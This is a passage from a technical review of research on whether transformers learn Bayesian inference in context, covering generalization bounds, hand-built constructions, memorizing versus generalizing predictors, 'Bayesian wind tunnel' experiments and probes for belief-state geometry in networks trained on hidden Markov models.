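apart from logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of training prompts, p is the number of examples in each, m is the number of features the network computes, d is the dimension of an example, and α measures how smoothly the ideal answer varies with the examples. More features let the network approximate the ideal answer better but require more data. In experiments with a GPT-2 style transformer, a formula of this shape accounted for 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, while formulas with only N or only p accounted for 3% or less.

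The paper's title overstates its result. The bound applies to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, which is suitable only when the order of the examples does not matter. The bound also assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest training loss.

### Weights that could compute the answer

In one construction for the urns, an attention layer averages over the earlier draws to get the fraction of reds. This fraction and the position in the sequence together give the counts, which a multilayer perceptron converts into a prediction.

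*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gives a construction for a harder process, in which each new token depends on one of the last few tokens. How often it depends on each position is a latent variable that changes from sequence to sequence, and the exact posterior has no simple formula. The construction specifies the weights of a three-layer transformer. The first layer divides the credit for each token among the earlier positions according to how well each one predicts it. If a token had a probability of 0.6 given the previous token and 0.2 given the one before that, the two positions would get 0.75 and 0.25 of the credit. The second layer averages this credit over the sequence, and the third uses these averages to weight its predictions.

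Together, these steps are equivalent to one iteration of mirror descent, an optimization method suited to quantities that must sum to one. D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that the result is a first-order approximation to the Bayes-optimal predictor. Running the method to convergence would give the single most likely set of weights for the positions, which generally differs from the posterior average that the ideal observer uses. The evidence that training finds the construction's weights is experimental: D'Angelo and Flammarion trained transformers from scratch and found predictions and attention patterns that closely matched the construction.

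Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, makes the much broader claim that every transformer of a certain type performs belief propagation. This algorithm computes posteriors by passing messages along a graph whose nodes are variables. It is exact on a tree, but on a graph with loops it may count the same evidence twice. In Coppola's version, a node combines two independent messages by adding their log-odds. In the urn example, one red ball gives urn A a posterior of 0.727, and combining two such messages gives 0.877, the same result as Bayes' rule.

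Coppola proved the general theorem with the proof checker Lean, but the theorem establishes less than the title suggests. The proof builds the graph from the transformer's weights, so running the transformer and passing messages on the graph are the same computation by definition. This is also true for random weights, so an untrained transformer would count as a Bayesian network in this sense even though its predictions about the urns would be useless. We therefore can't infer from the theorem what a network has learned. The theorem is also about a special kind of layer that converts its inputs to log-odds before adding them, which the standard transformer layer doesn't do.

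Coppola's result about exact posteriors is a construction that uses hand-chosen weights and an input that describes the graph, with one token for each node and an index for each neighbor. Ordinary text doesn't give a language model this description. Coppola also trained a small standard transformer on two-variable graphs, using the exact posteriors as targets, and its answers on new graphs were off by less than 0.001 on average. Coppola acknowledges that the trained network's internal computations need not be those of belief propagation.

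*Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models* (Fu, 2026) combines belief propagation with expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between estimating hidden variables and refitting the model's parameters to those estimates. Fu treats attention as the estimating step and the change of weights from one layer to the next as the refitting step. This is an analogy supported by approximations, since a trained transformer uses the same weights for every input and doesn't refit them as it runs. Fu's version of belief propagation also keeps only the most probable value of each hidden variable, which in the urn game would mean choosing urn A and answering 0.8. The evidence is mainly plots in which related words cluster, and Fu leaves quantitative tests to future work.

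### What gradient descent finds

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, calculated how training on log loss changes a single attention layer at each step, but not where training ends up. Attention shifts toward positions whose content reduces the loss more than average, and the content of each position changes to suit the positions that attend to it. These effects reinforce each other, so positions specialize. Agarwal and colleagues compare this process to expectation-maximization, but call the comparison an interpretive framework because they have not proved that each round brings an improvement.

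For very simple networks, there are proofs of what training leads to. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that training a single-layer transformer to predict yes-or-no labels converges quickly. However, the training targets come from gradient descent, and the trained transformer performs one step of a variant of gradient descent rather than computing the posterior predictive.

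*Adaptive Mean Estimation by In-Context Learning* (Eppert, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a training theorem for Bayesian behavior. In its task, the network sees n numbers and must estimate the center of the distribution they came from, without being told whether that distribution is normal or uniform. For normal data with a variance of one, the best estimate is the average, which has a squared error of 1/n. For uniform data with the same variance, the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers is much better. With 100 numbers, its squared error is about 0.0006, compared with 0.01 for the average. A good estimator must therefore infer the type of distribution as well as the center.

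A pair of attention heads can compute either the average of the data or approximately the midpoint between its largest and smallest values. Each head has one adjustable number. When that number is zero, the head outputs the average, and as it moves toward either extreme, the output approaches the largest or smallest value. Averaging two heads with opposite extreme settings therefore gives approximately the midpoint. Eppert and colleagues proved that gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, trains the network to identify the distribution and use the appropriate estimate. With high probability, the trained network's error is close to the best possible for normal data, and for uniform data it declines at nearly the best possible rate. The number of training tasks needs to grow only slightly faster than n.

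The theorem guarantees nearly optimal errors, which is weaker than matching the posterior average on each input. The network has only two estimators, and the heads that recognize the distribution stay fixed at random settings. Training first adjusts how the network chooses between the estimators, then adjusts the estimators. Eppert and colleagues stress that bounds like Wakayama and Suzuki's, which assume the network has reached the lowest training loss, do not show that gradient training learns the required mechanism. In their experiments, networks trained without separate stages developed the same division of labor, which suggests that the stages mainly make the proof easier.

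## Comparing a network's predictions with the exact Bayesian answer

Proofs about what networks learn in training cover only very simple ones. For larger networks, researchers have to run experiments that compare the networks' predictions with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Mikulik and colleagues did this in 2020 and found that their networks' predictions came close to the observer's.

In 2023 Raventós and colleagues found that transformers can depart systematically from the optimum. They trained transformers on linear regression problems from a fixed collection. When the collection was small, a transformer's answers resembled those of an ideal observer that knew the collection. Once the collection exceeded a critical size, the answers resembled those of ridge regression, a standard method that is optimal when every problem is new. Ridge regression does worse on the training data than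 the ideal observer, so the optimality theorem cannot explain why a transformer would learn to give similar answers to ridge regression.

### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues studied this puzzle in their urn experiment and two other settings. In each, they trained small transformers on a fixed set of tasks drawn from a broad source. They varied the number of tasks, called the task diversity, from 4 to 4,096. They call the narrow-prior model, which allows only the training tasks, the memorizing predictor. The broad-prior model, whose prior is the source itself, is called the generalizing predictor.

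- **Urns.** Each task is an urn with random proportions of 8, 12 or 16 kinds of ball. The memorizing predictor weights every training urn by the probability it gives to the draws so far. The generalizing predictor needs only counts. If n_k of the first n balls are of kind k, and there are m kinds, it gives kind k a probability of (n_k + 1)/(n + m).
- **Linear regression.** Each task is a list of 8, 12 or 16 weights. The network sees inputs with noisy outputs and predicts the output for a new input. The memorizing predictor averages the training tasks' weights according to how well each task fits the examples, and the generalizing predictor is ridge regression.
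- **Classification.** Each task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. The network sees noisy versions of several items with their labels, then another noisy version of one of them, and must give its label. The memorizing predictor ignores the examples and uses the labels from training. The generalizing predictor copies the labels of the examples that most resemble the query.

To place a network between the two predictors, Wurgaft and colleagues used a relative distance:

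relative distance = ½ × [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)]

Here h is the network's predictions, G the generalizing predictor's and M the memorizing predictor's. The distance d is the symmetrized KL divergence for urns and classification, and a squared difference for regression. The relative distance is 0 if the network's predictions are identical to the generalizing predictor's and 1 if they are identical to the memorizing predictor's. In the two-urn game, for example, the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.80 after ten reds and the generalizing predictor gives 0.92. A network that gave 0.90 would have a relative distance of 0.17.

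The measure assumes that the network lies between the two predictors. A network that always predicted 0.5, whatever the draws, would score 2.97 after ten reds. Wurgaft and colleagues set scores above 1 to 1, so this network would get the same score as a perfect memorizer. They also report the absolute distances, which would reveal such a case.

Networks trained on regression and classification followed the same pattern as those trained on urns. They memorized when there were few tasks, generalized when there were many, and drifted from generalizing to memorizing at intermediate numbers. During this drift, a network's performance on new tasks improved and then got worse, for example with 256 urns, 64 regression tasks or 512 classification items.

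Raventós and colleagues claimed that above the critical number of tasks, further training only brings a transformer closer to the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer moved closer to both predictors, and apparently faster toward the memorizing one. They think such transformers would probably become memorizers eventually, but did not train them long enough to find out.

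Researchers also disagree about whether to call the generalizing behavior Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues called it "non-Bayesian" because it is not optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is optimal for the distribution those tasks were drawn from, so whether a network counts as Bayesian depends on which prior one assumes.

### A formula for the transition

The memorizing predictor almost always has the lower training loss, so why would a network learn to generalize first? Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that training favors simple solutions until the evidence against them builds up. They model training itself as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. After N training steps, the log-odds in favor of the memorizing predictor are

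η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is the amount by which the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training data exceeds the memorizing predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each one by compressing the predictor's code and any data it needs with four different programs, then taking the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor for urns has to store the proportions of every training urn, so K_M grows with the number of urns. The generalizing predictor takes a few lines of code however many urns there are.

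The formula then predicts the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorizing one. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the loss term, so this weight is small. As N grows, the loss term grows relative to the complexity term, and the weight rises. With more tasks, the memorizing predictor is more complex and its advantage in loss is smaller, so the switch to it comes later.

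Of the three fitted parameters, γ sets how much each training step counts as evidence, α sets how quickly additional training loses its effect, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them once for each grid of 11 training runs, on 80% of the combinations of task diversity and training time, and kept the rest for testing. An earlier method by Park and colleagues fits a separate weight for every combination, which would take more than 900 parameters for many of these grids.

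With three parameters, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well. The average R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.97 for regression, the average rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification. The formula's predicted weights also had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the measured relative distances, which were not used in the fitting. The analysis did not require access to the networks' own weights.

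The formula also predicts when a network will switch. Setting η to zero shows that the switching time is proportional to the ratio of the complexity term to γΔL, raised to the power 1/(1−α). If α were 0.5, doubling that ratio would quadruple the switching time. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this prediction with runs of up to 10 million steps, 100 times as long as their usual runs. Switching times did grow faster than the number of tasks, although the last two observed switches deviated from the predicted curve.

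The formula does not apply at the very start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor, and Wurgaft and colleagues chose the starting point by a rule of thumb. In three of the classification conditions, their complexity estimate failed to explain why transformers memorized small sets of items so readily. They fixed this by multiplying the code size of the generalizing predictor by five. Bowers and Davis criticized this kind of after-the-fact adjustment in psychology, though here it affected only a small part of the results.

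The learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) also has effects that the formula leaves out. At a constant rate, some transformers stalled before they fully switched to memorizing. Gradually reducing the rate helped, but in regression the benefit disappeared when the warm-up period was 5,000 steps instead of 500.

Even a perfect fit would describe only outputs. A network can produce the average of two predictors' outputs without containing either predictor.

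### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) wanted to know how small a network's errors can get. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, they built "Bayesian wind tunnels", which are tasks with an exactly known posterior and far too many hypotheses for a network to memorize.

In the mapping task, each sequence comes from a new random one-to-one mapping from a set of 20 symbols to itself. The network sees pairs of inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input. The ideal observer gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared, so its uncertainty falls from 4.3 bits at the start to 1 bit when two outputs remain. In the tracking task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states and opens with a description of that model. The other tasks are linear regression with three weights and a recall task, in which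 the network sees pairs of symbols and later supplies the partner of a given symbol.

Agarwal and colleagues mainly compared the entropy of the network's predictions with that of the ideal observer's. Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters had an average error of 0.003 bits on mappings and 0.000075 bits on tracking. When tracking sequences were 2.5 times longer than those in training, the error rose to 0.029 bits. It rose smoothly past the training length, which suggests that the transformer had learned an update it could keep applying. For regression, the KL divergence from the exact answer was 0.034 nats.

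Entropy alone is a weak measure because a network can match it with the wrong probabilities. After two reds in the urn game, for example, a network that gave red a probability of 0.262 instead of 0.738 would have exactly the right entropy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also checked the KL divergence on the other tasks, and found about 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the mapping task.

The tracking results are harder to interpret because the paper states in one place that the network predicts the next symbol and in another that it predicts the hidden state. If the training targets were hidden states, the network was trained directly to compute the posterior, and the result would not show that next-token prediction leads to it. Two of the reported figures also conflict. The average KL divergence is 0.00011 nats, and the average total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences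 in probability) is 0.018. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to about 0.0074 for this divergence, so at least one figure must be wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared four kinds of network. These included Mamba, a recurrent design in which the current input controls how the memory changes, and a multilayer perceptron, which had neither attention nor a memory.

| Network | Mapping error (bits) | Tracking error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
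|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

They explain the pattern by which of three abilities each architecture has: accumulating evidence about something fixed, updating beliefs about something that changes, and looking up a stored item by its content. In their account, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two but struggles with lookup, LSTMs can only accumulate evidence, and multilayer perceptrons have none.

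The comparison does not support such a firm ranking. The transformer in the table made tracking errors about 650 times larger than those of the transformer described above, although both have about 2.7 million parameters. Mamba beats only the weaker transformer. Agarwal and colleagues call their account a "structural theorem", but the evidence is experimental, and they acknowledge that better starting weights or settings might narrow the gaps. In the experiments of Xie, Liang and colleagues, an LSTM trained on documents from hidden Markov models reached nearly the same loss as a transformer, so the LSTM's failure here may come from the training setup. The recall task also involves no uncertainty, so it tests memory more than Bayesian inference.

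Agarwal and colleagues found some regular structure inside the transformers. Attention works by comparing a query vector at one position with key vectors at others. In the mapping task, the first layer gave different input symbols nearly perpendicular keys, and removing one attention head in that layer did far more damage than removing any other. In deeper layers, attention concentrated on the possibilities the evidence had not ruled out. These attention patterns settled early in training. Later, the outputs of the attention layers spread out along a smooth curve, ordered by the ideal observer's entropy, while the predictions became more precise.

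In the mapping task, the ideal observer's entropy for a new input depends only on how many pairs have appeared, so a network that merely counted pairs could produce the same curve without representing its own uncertainty. A network could also match the ideal observer's predictions without representing a posterior over the 2.4 billion billion possible mappings. It needs only to keep a list of used outputs and spread its probability evenly over the rest.

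### Errors that the ideal observer also makes

Bowers and Davis objected that any sensible strategy will come close to the optimum. One way to answer them is to test networks in cases where the ideal observer does badly because its assumptions are false. If a network has learned the same assumptions, it should do equally badly.

Feder and Urbanke (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Learning Source Structure*. In one of their generative models, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values between 1 and 8. The two values change independently, and each one's next value depends only on its current value. A predictor that knows this can learn two small tables of probabilities for each sequence instead of one large table.

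After training a transformer on such sequences, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the labels of the 64 tokens. An ideal observer that still assumes the training recipe models the scrambled sequences as two independent processes that are no longer there, and no amount of data corrects this error. Feder and Urbanke calculated that its loss would stay 2.237 bits per token above that of a predictor given the scrambled source. After 1,024 tokens of the test sequences, the ideal observer's excess loss was 2.299 bits per token and the transformer's was 2.309.

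Another test changed the probabilities partway through a sequence without signalling the change. In theory, changing the tables for both values should add twice as much loss as changing one. This gave a predicted extra loss of 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350.

These results are strong evidence that the transformer had learned to treat tokens as independent pairs, but weaker evidence that it used Bayes' rule. A simpler predictor that counted transitions separately for the two values would also approach the 2.237-bit limit on scrambled sequences.

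Feder and Urbanke isolated the effect of the prior by training one transformer on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias. On new 256-toss sequences from the 20% and 80% coins, the first transformer's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. The difference between ideal Bayesian observers with the corresponding priors was 2.290 bits.

### Changes that spoil the match

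A network that closely matches the exact posterior on one task may not do so on a similar one. Yudi Xie (2025), in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network*, trained networks to classify artificial data from a known generative model. On a simple task, the outputs closely matched the exact posterior over the classes. A few changes to the task made an accurate match much harder to reach. Xie attributes the difference to several factors, including how complex the posterior is and whether there are enough data to learn it.

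Feder and Urbanke's experiments show how a reference model can help diagnose such a failure. A harder version of their task has 16 tokens, and the pairing changes with every sequence, so the network has to infer which tokens belong together. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal observer's loss was 0.038 bits above that of a predictor given the true source. Transformers with two layers were 0.134 and 0.143 bits above it in two runs. Both are slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor built without the assumption that tokens come in pairs, which suggests that the small transformers had not learned to find the pairs. Transformers with eight layers and four times as much training data reached 0.040 bits.

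More capacity does not always help. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a follow-up to the wind-tunnel experiments, tested whether transformers can infer which kind of rule produced a sequence. Half of the sequences used a shift, and the other half used an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. A shift adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16. If the first two examples fit the same shift, the posterior probability of a shift is 0.938, because an arbitrary mapping would fit by luck only one time in 15. If a third example also fits, the posterior rises to 0.995.

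A transformer learned this task fairly well when the tokens were the numbers 0 to 15, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. It failed, with an error of 1.28 bits, when each sequence renamed the numbers at random and opened with a key that gave their order. A transformer 112 times larger also failed. When all sequences used the same renaming, the error was only 0.009 bits. Transformers also succeeded, even with names that changed between sequences, when the rule was that applying the mapping twice returns the original symbol, which takes no arithmetic to recognize.

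Bayes' rule doesn't depend on what the symbols are called, so the ideal observer does equally well under any names. The failure is therefore a property of transformers, which comparison with the ideal observer could reveal but not predict. Dalal and colleagues traced it to combining two steps, decoding the key and then doing the arithmetic. A transformer trained only to decode the key was 100% accurate, but one trained to do both steps was right 18.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

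### Same predictions, different beliefs

Even a perfect match doesn't show which posterior a network has inferred, because different posteriors can give the same prediction. Aswadi and colleagues give an example from regression. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise, and a single example has inputs (1, 1) and output 1. A bell-shaped prior on the weights leads to a posterior centered on (0.5, 0.5). A prior under which some weights are likely to be exactly zero favors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which also average to (0.5, 0.5).

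For a new input of (1, −1), the average prediction is 0 under both priors. But values near 0 are the most likely under the bell-shaped prior, while the output is probably near 1 or −1 under the other. Wurgaft and colleagues compared average predictions in their regression setting, as Raventós and colleagues had done, and these posteriors cannot be distinguished that way.

Comparing full probability distributions for the next observation helps with regression, but not with urns, because the probability of the next ball after a given sequence of draws depends only on the average of the posterior. Posteriors with the same average can differ only in their predictions about several draws together, as with the two observers who agreed about the next ball but not about whether the next two would match.

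### Sampling a network's own continuations

Aswadi and colleagues recover a network's implied prior and posterior from its long continuations, using a method from statistics called predictive Monte Carlo. The network generates each continuation one token at a time, and each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

If 1,000 continuations of two reds were sampled from the ideal observer of the two-urn game, the proportion of red would settle near 0.8 in about 877 of them and near 0.3 in the other 123, because the posterior probabilities of the two urns are 0.877 and 0.123. A predictor that always gave red a probability of 0.738 would agree with the ideal observer on the next ball, but the proportion of red would settle near 0.738 in all its continuations.

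Each continuation has a finite length, so the result is approximate. With 450 draws from an urn that is 80% red, the observed proportion typically differs from 80% by about two percentage points. Other kinds of data use a different summary in place of the proportion. Regression uses the best-fitting weights, and Markov chains, where each token depends on the previous one, use a table of how often each token follows each possible previous token.

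Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to transformers trained on urns, regression and Markov chains. When the training set contained only a few tasks, the recovered prior concentrated on those tasks. After prompts from the training tasks, the recovered posterior matched the memorizing predictor's, although less closely for Markov chains, which have 90 unknown probabilities to estimate. The recovered posteriors also showed the shift toward generalizing with more tasks and the temporary generalization at intermediate numbers of tasks. The earlier findings were therefore not just artifacts of comparing predictions.

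The two approaches gave different results in one case, the urns. The recovered posteriors showed the shift from memorizing to generalizing as the number of tasks grew, but comparing predictions on prompts of 16 balls did not. Aswadi and colleagues point out that the transformer behaves more like the memorizing predictor early in a sequence. The continuations ran to 255 balls, so they also reflect its later behavior. Comparing predictions on longer sequences might have shown the shift too, as it did for Wurgaft and colleagues.

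The method requires that the order of observations not matter, at least in the long run. Nobody has verified this condition for the transformers trained on urns and regression. If it fails, the continuations may not converge in a way that reflects any posterior. An ideal observer meets the condition automatically, but a trained network only approximates one, and small errors could build up over hundreds of generated tokens. Researchers have checked related conditions in other models, for example by running martingale tests on pretrained language models.

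A recovered posterior that matches a known answer is good evidence that the method worked, but one that matches no known answer is hard to interpret. When a transformer trained on eight tasks was given prompts from new regression tasks, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing predictor. The transformer may have learned a third way of responding to unfamiliar tasks, or the condition the method requires may have failed, in which case the recovered distribution is not a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues do not know which happened, and there is no practical way to test it yet.

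## Looking for posterior probabilities inside networks trained on hidden Markov models

Sampled continuations give only indirect evidence about what a network has inferred. A more direct method is to calculate the ideal observer's posterior for every input and look for it in the network's activations. Most researchers who have tried this used hidden Markov models, where the posterior is easy to calculate and changes with every symbol.

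### Belief states and how to update them

The hidden state in a hidden Markov model can change from one symbol to the next, unlike the urn in the urn game, which stays the same throughout. The ideal observer therefore has to use each symbol as evidence about the state and also account for the chance that the state has changed. Its posterior over the current hidden state, given the sequence so far, is called its belief state.

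*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work. A small example in the paper is the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states, S0, S1 and SR, are named for the symbol that comes next. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle gives each state a probability of 1/3.

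Let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. For each symbol x, let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, if it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The update rule is

new belief = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries of ηT(x). This sum equals the probability the observer gave x before seeing it.

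Suppose the first symbol is 0. S0 always emits 0 and moves to S1, so its prior probability of 1/3 goes to S1. SR emits 0 half the time and moves to S0, so half of its 1/3, or 1/6, goes to S0. S1 cannot emit 0, so it contributes nothing. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a belief of 1/3 for S0, 2/3 for S1 and 0 for SR. If the next symbol is 1, the process must have been in S1, because S0 cannot emit 1. S1 always moves to SR, so the observer is now certain that the state is SR.

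| Seen so far | Belief (S0, S1, SR) | Probability that the next symbol is 0 | Probability that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Three of these beliefs imply the same 50/50 odds for the next symbol but different odds for the symbol after it, so beliefs can differ even when their next-symbol predictions are the same.

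The process has three hidden states, but the observer can be in seven belief states: the four uncertain ones in the table and three in which it is certain of the hidden state. According to computational mechanics, predicting a process usually takes a more complex model than generating it, because the predictor also has to infer which hidden state the process is in.

### A fractal in the activations

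For their main experiment, Shai, Marzen and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the current state's symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

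After an A, the observer's belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, it becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Seeing the B first would swap the first two numbers, so the belief depends on the order of the symbols and not only on their counts, which were enough for the urns.

A belief over three states corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Seeing an A maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle on the side of the A corner, and B and C do the same for their corners. There are nine smaller copies after two symbols and 27 after three. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. This shape is not apparent in a string such as ABBCA. Shai, Marzen and colleagues chose Mess3 because a network was unlikely to match such an intricate prediction by accident.

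They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences of up to ten symbols. Then they ran it on every possible input, recorded the 64 numbers in the residual stream after the last layer, and fitted a linear regression from those numbers to the ideal observer's three probabilities. The regression had a mean squared error of about 0.0004, and its plotted output showed the predicted fractal.

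With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might produce almost any shape. Shai, Marzen and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, and the error was about the same. They also shuffled which belief went with which input. The regression then placed every input at the center of the triangle, as a regression does when there is no relationship to fit. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, becoming more accurate as the network's loss fell.

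The fractal comes from applying Bayes' rule repeatedly, and any accurate linear readout of the three probabilities would reproduce it. The picture is therefore more striking than the underlying finding that the three probabilities are linearly decodable.

Mess3 also has a weakness as a test, because the beliefs can be calculated from the next-symbol predictions and vice versa. The ideal probability that the next symbol is A is 0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief in state A), and the same formula holds for B and C. Since the network is trained to output these predictions, finding the beliefs in its last layer does not show that it tracks anything beyond the predictions.

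### Beliefs that the next prediction does not reveal

The Random-Random-XOR process (RRXOR), from the earlier discussion of hidden causes, is a better test. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to a transformer trained on RRXOR. Across all pairs of belief states, the distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between the next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore represented differences between belief states that did not affect its next-bit predictions. For Mess3, both comparisons gave a close match, as expected.

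The regression could not recover the beliefs from any single layer of this transformer, and succeeded only when Shai, Marzen and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. They argue that the last layer only has to produce the next prediction, so the network can discard other distinctions before that layer, as long as they remain available at some layer for later positions to use. This is plausible, but joining the layers also gives the regression at least 256 numbers to work with, and RRXOR can produce at most 512 different sequences of ten bits. The held-out check they describe is for Mess3, but it would have been more informative for RRXOR, where overfitting is a greater risk.

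Still, RRXOR is the stronger evidence of the two. The blog post that first announced the Mess3 result left RRXOR out, and in a later review of *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai said his most concrete change would be to include it.

In theory, a network that predicts as well as possible must encode the beliefs somewhere, but not necessarily in a form that a linear map can read. Rick Goldstein chose the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Trained transformers do represent them linearly, which is therefore an experimental finding about gradient descent. Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks trained on the same processes.

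### Information that a network may not use

The main objection to these findings, as to probing in general, is that the network may not use the information that probes find. Shai, Marzen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network updates the posterior probabilities by Bayes' rule or uses them to make its predictions.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) shows how serious the problem can be. X trained two-layer transformers on hidden Markov models with four hidden states and six symbols. The transition probabilities were the same in all three conditions, but the symbols gave strong, medium or weak evidence about the current state. X trained five networks in each condition.

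A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78 in the three conditions. But the probe did about as well on untrained transformers with random weights, and a probe given only the last four symbols did better than either. The table gives the KL divergence between the true and recovered beliefs, so lower is better.

| Evidence from each symbol | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
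|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Weak | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

An untrained transformer can pass this test because its random weights still mix recent symbols into the residual stream, and in these processes the recent symbols nearly determine the belief. Kalburge and Lengyel's "readout fallacy" is the same problem in another setting.

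X's networks were trained only briefly, though. Training stopped once a network's loss came within 0.02 nats of the ideal observer's, after at most 30 passes through 1,200 sequences. This target was too easy in the weak-evidence condition. The probabilities listed in X imply that a predictor that ignored the sequence and always gave each symbol its overall frequency would be less than 0.019 nats worse than the ideal observer. The trained networks were 0.019 nats worse on average, so they had apparently learned almost nothing about the hidden states. Failures in that condition are therefore poor evidence of what transformers can represent. The 2024 transformer trained for far longer, and its fractal sharpened during training, so the random-weights explanation cannot account for the whole Mess3 result.

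X also sorted the activations into four clusters, one for each hidden state, and then replaced a network's activation at one position with an activation from another sequence. With strong evidence, a replacement from a different cluster changed the output by 0.236 nats, compared with 0.009 for a replacement from the same cluster. With medium evidence the figures were 0.080 and 0.007, and with weak evidence 0.003 and 0.001.

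In a second test, X replaced the activation with the average activation of the cluster for a chosen state and compared the network's output with the symbol probabilities for that state. With strong evidence, using the chosen state's average reduced the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while using a wrong state's average raised it to 0.938. With weak evidence, the two averages gave almost the same result.

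These interventions may be less informative than they seem. X's label for the activations suggests that they come from the end of the network's second and last layer. If so, replacing an activation replaces the network's prediction with its prediction for another sequence, and the test shows only that sequences in the same cluster lead to similar predictions.

With medium evidence, one measure did separate trained networks from untrained ones. X counted how often activations moved from one cluster to another and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. The divergence was 0.221 for trained networks and 0.271 for untrained ones. With strong evidence, there was no clear difference. Running the activations through a sparse autoencoder first did not help in any condition.

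An untrained control like X's takes little compute and would make later probe studies more convincing. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), for example, compares its probe results with those of control networks.

### How attention approximates the update

Another way to answer the objection is to work out how the network calculates what the probe finds. It is hard to see how a transformer could apply the update rule, because each belief depends on the one before it, while attention handles all positions at once. In a progress report, Simplex (2025) describes this as a deep tension in its original results.

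Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best update would be for a single attention layer. Such a layer adds up contributions from earlier positions, and each contribution can depend only on the symbol at its own position. Their answer, the constrained belief, is

starting belief + Σ (belief given one symbol alone − starting belief)

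where the sum runs over all the symbols so far and every term is about the current hidden state. Each symbol shifts the belief by as much as it would if it were the only one the observer had seen.

Older symbols matter less because the state may have changed since. In Mess3, if the state moves to each of the other two states with probability m, a symbol's effect is multiplied by 1 − 3m at every step. In one of the settings that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, a state emits its own symbol with probability 0.6 and m is 0.15, so the factor is 0.55.

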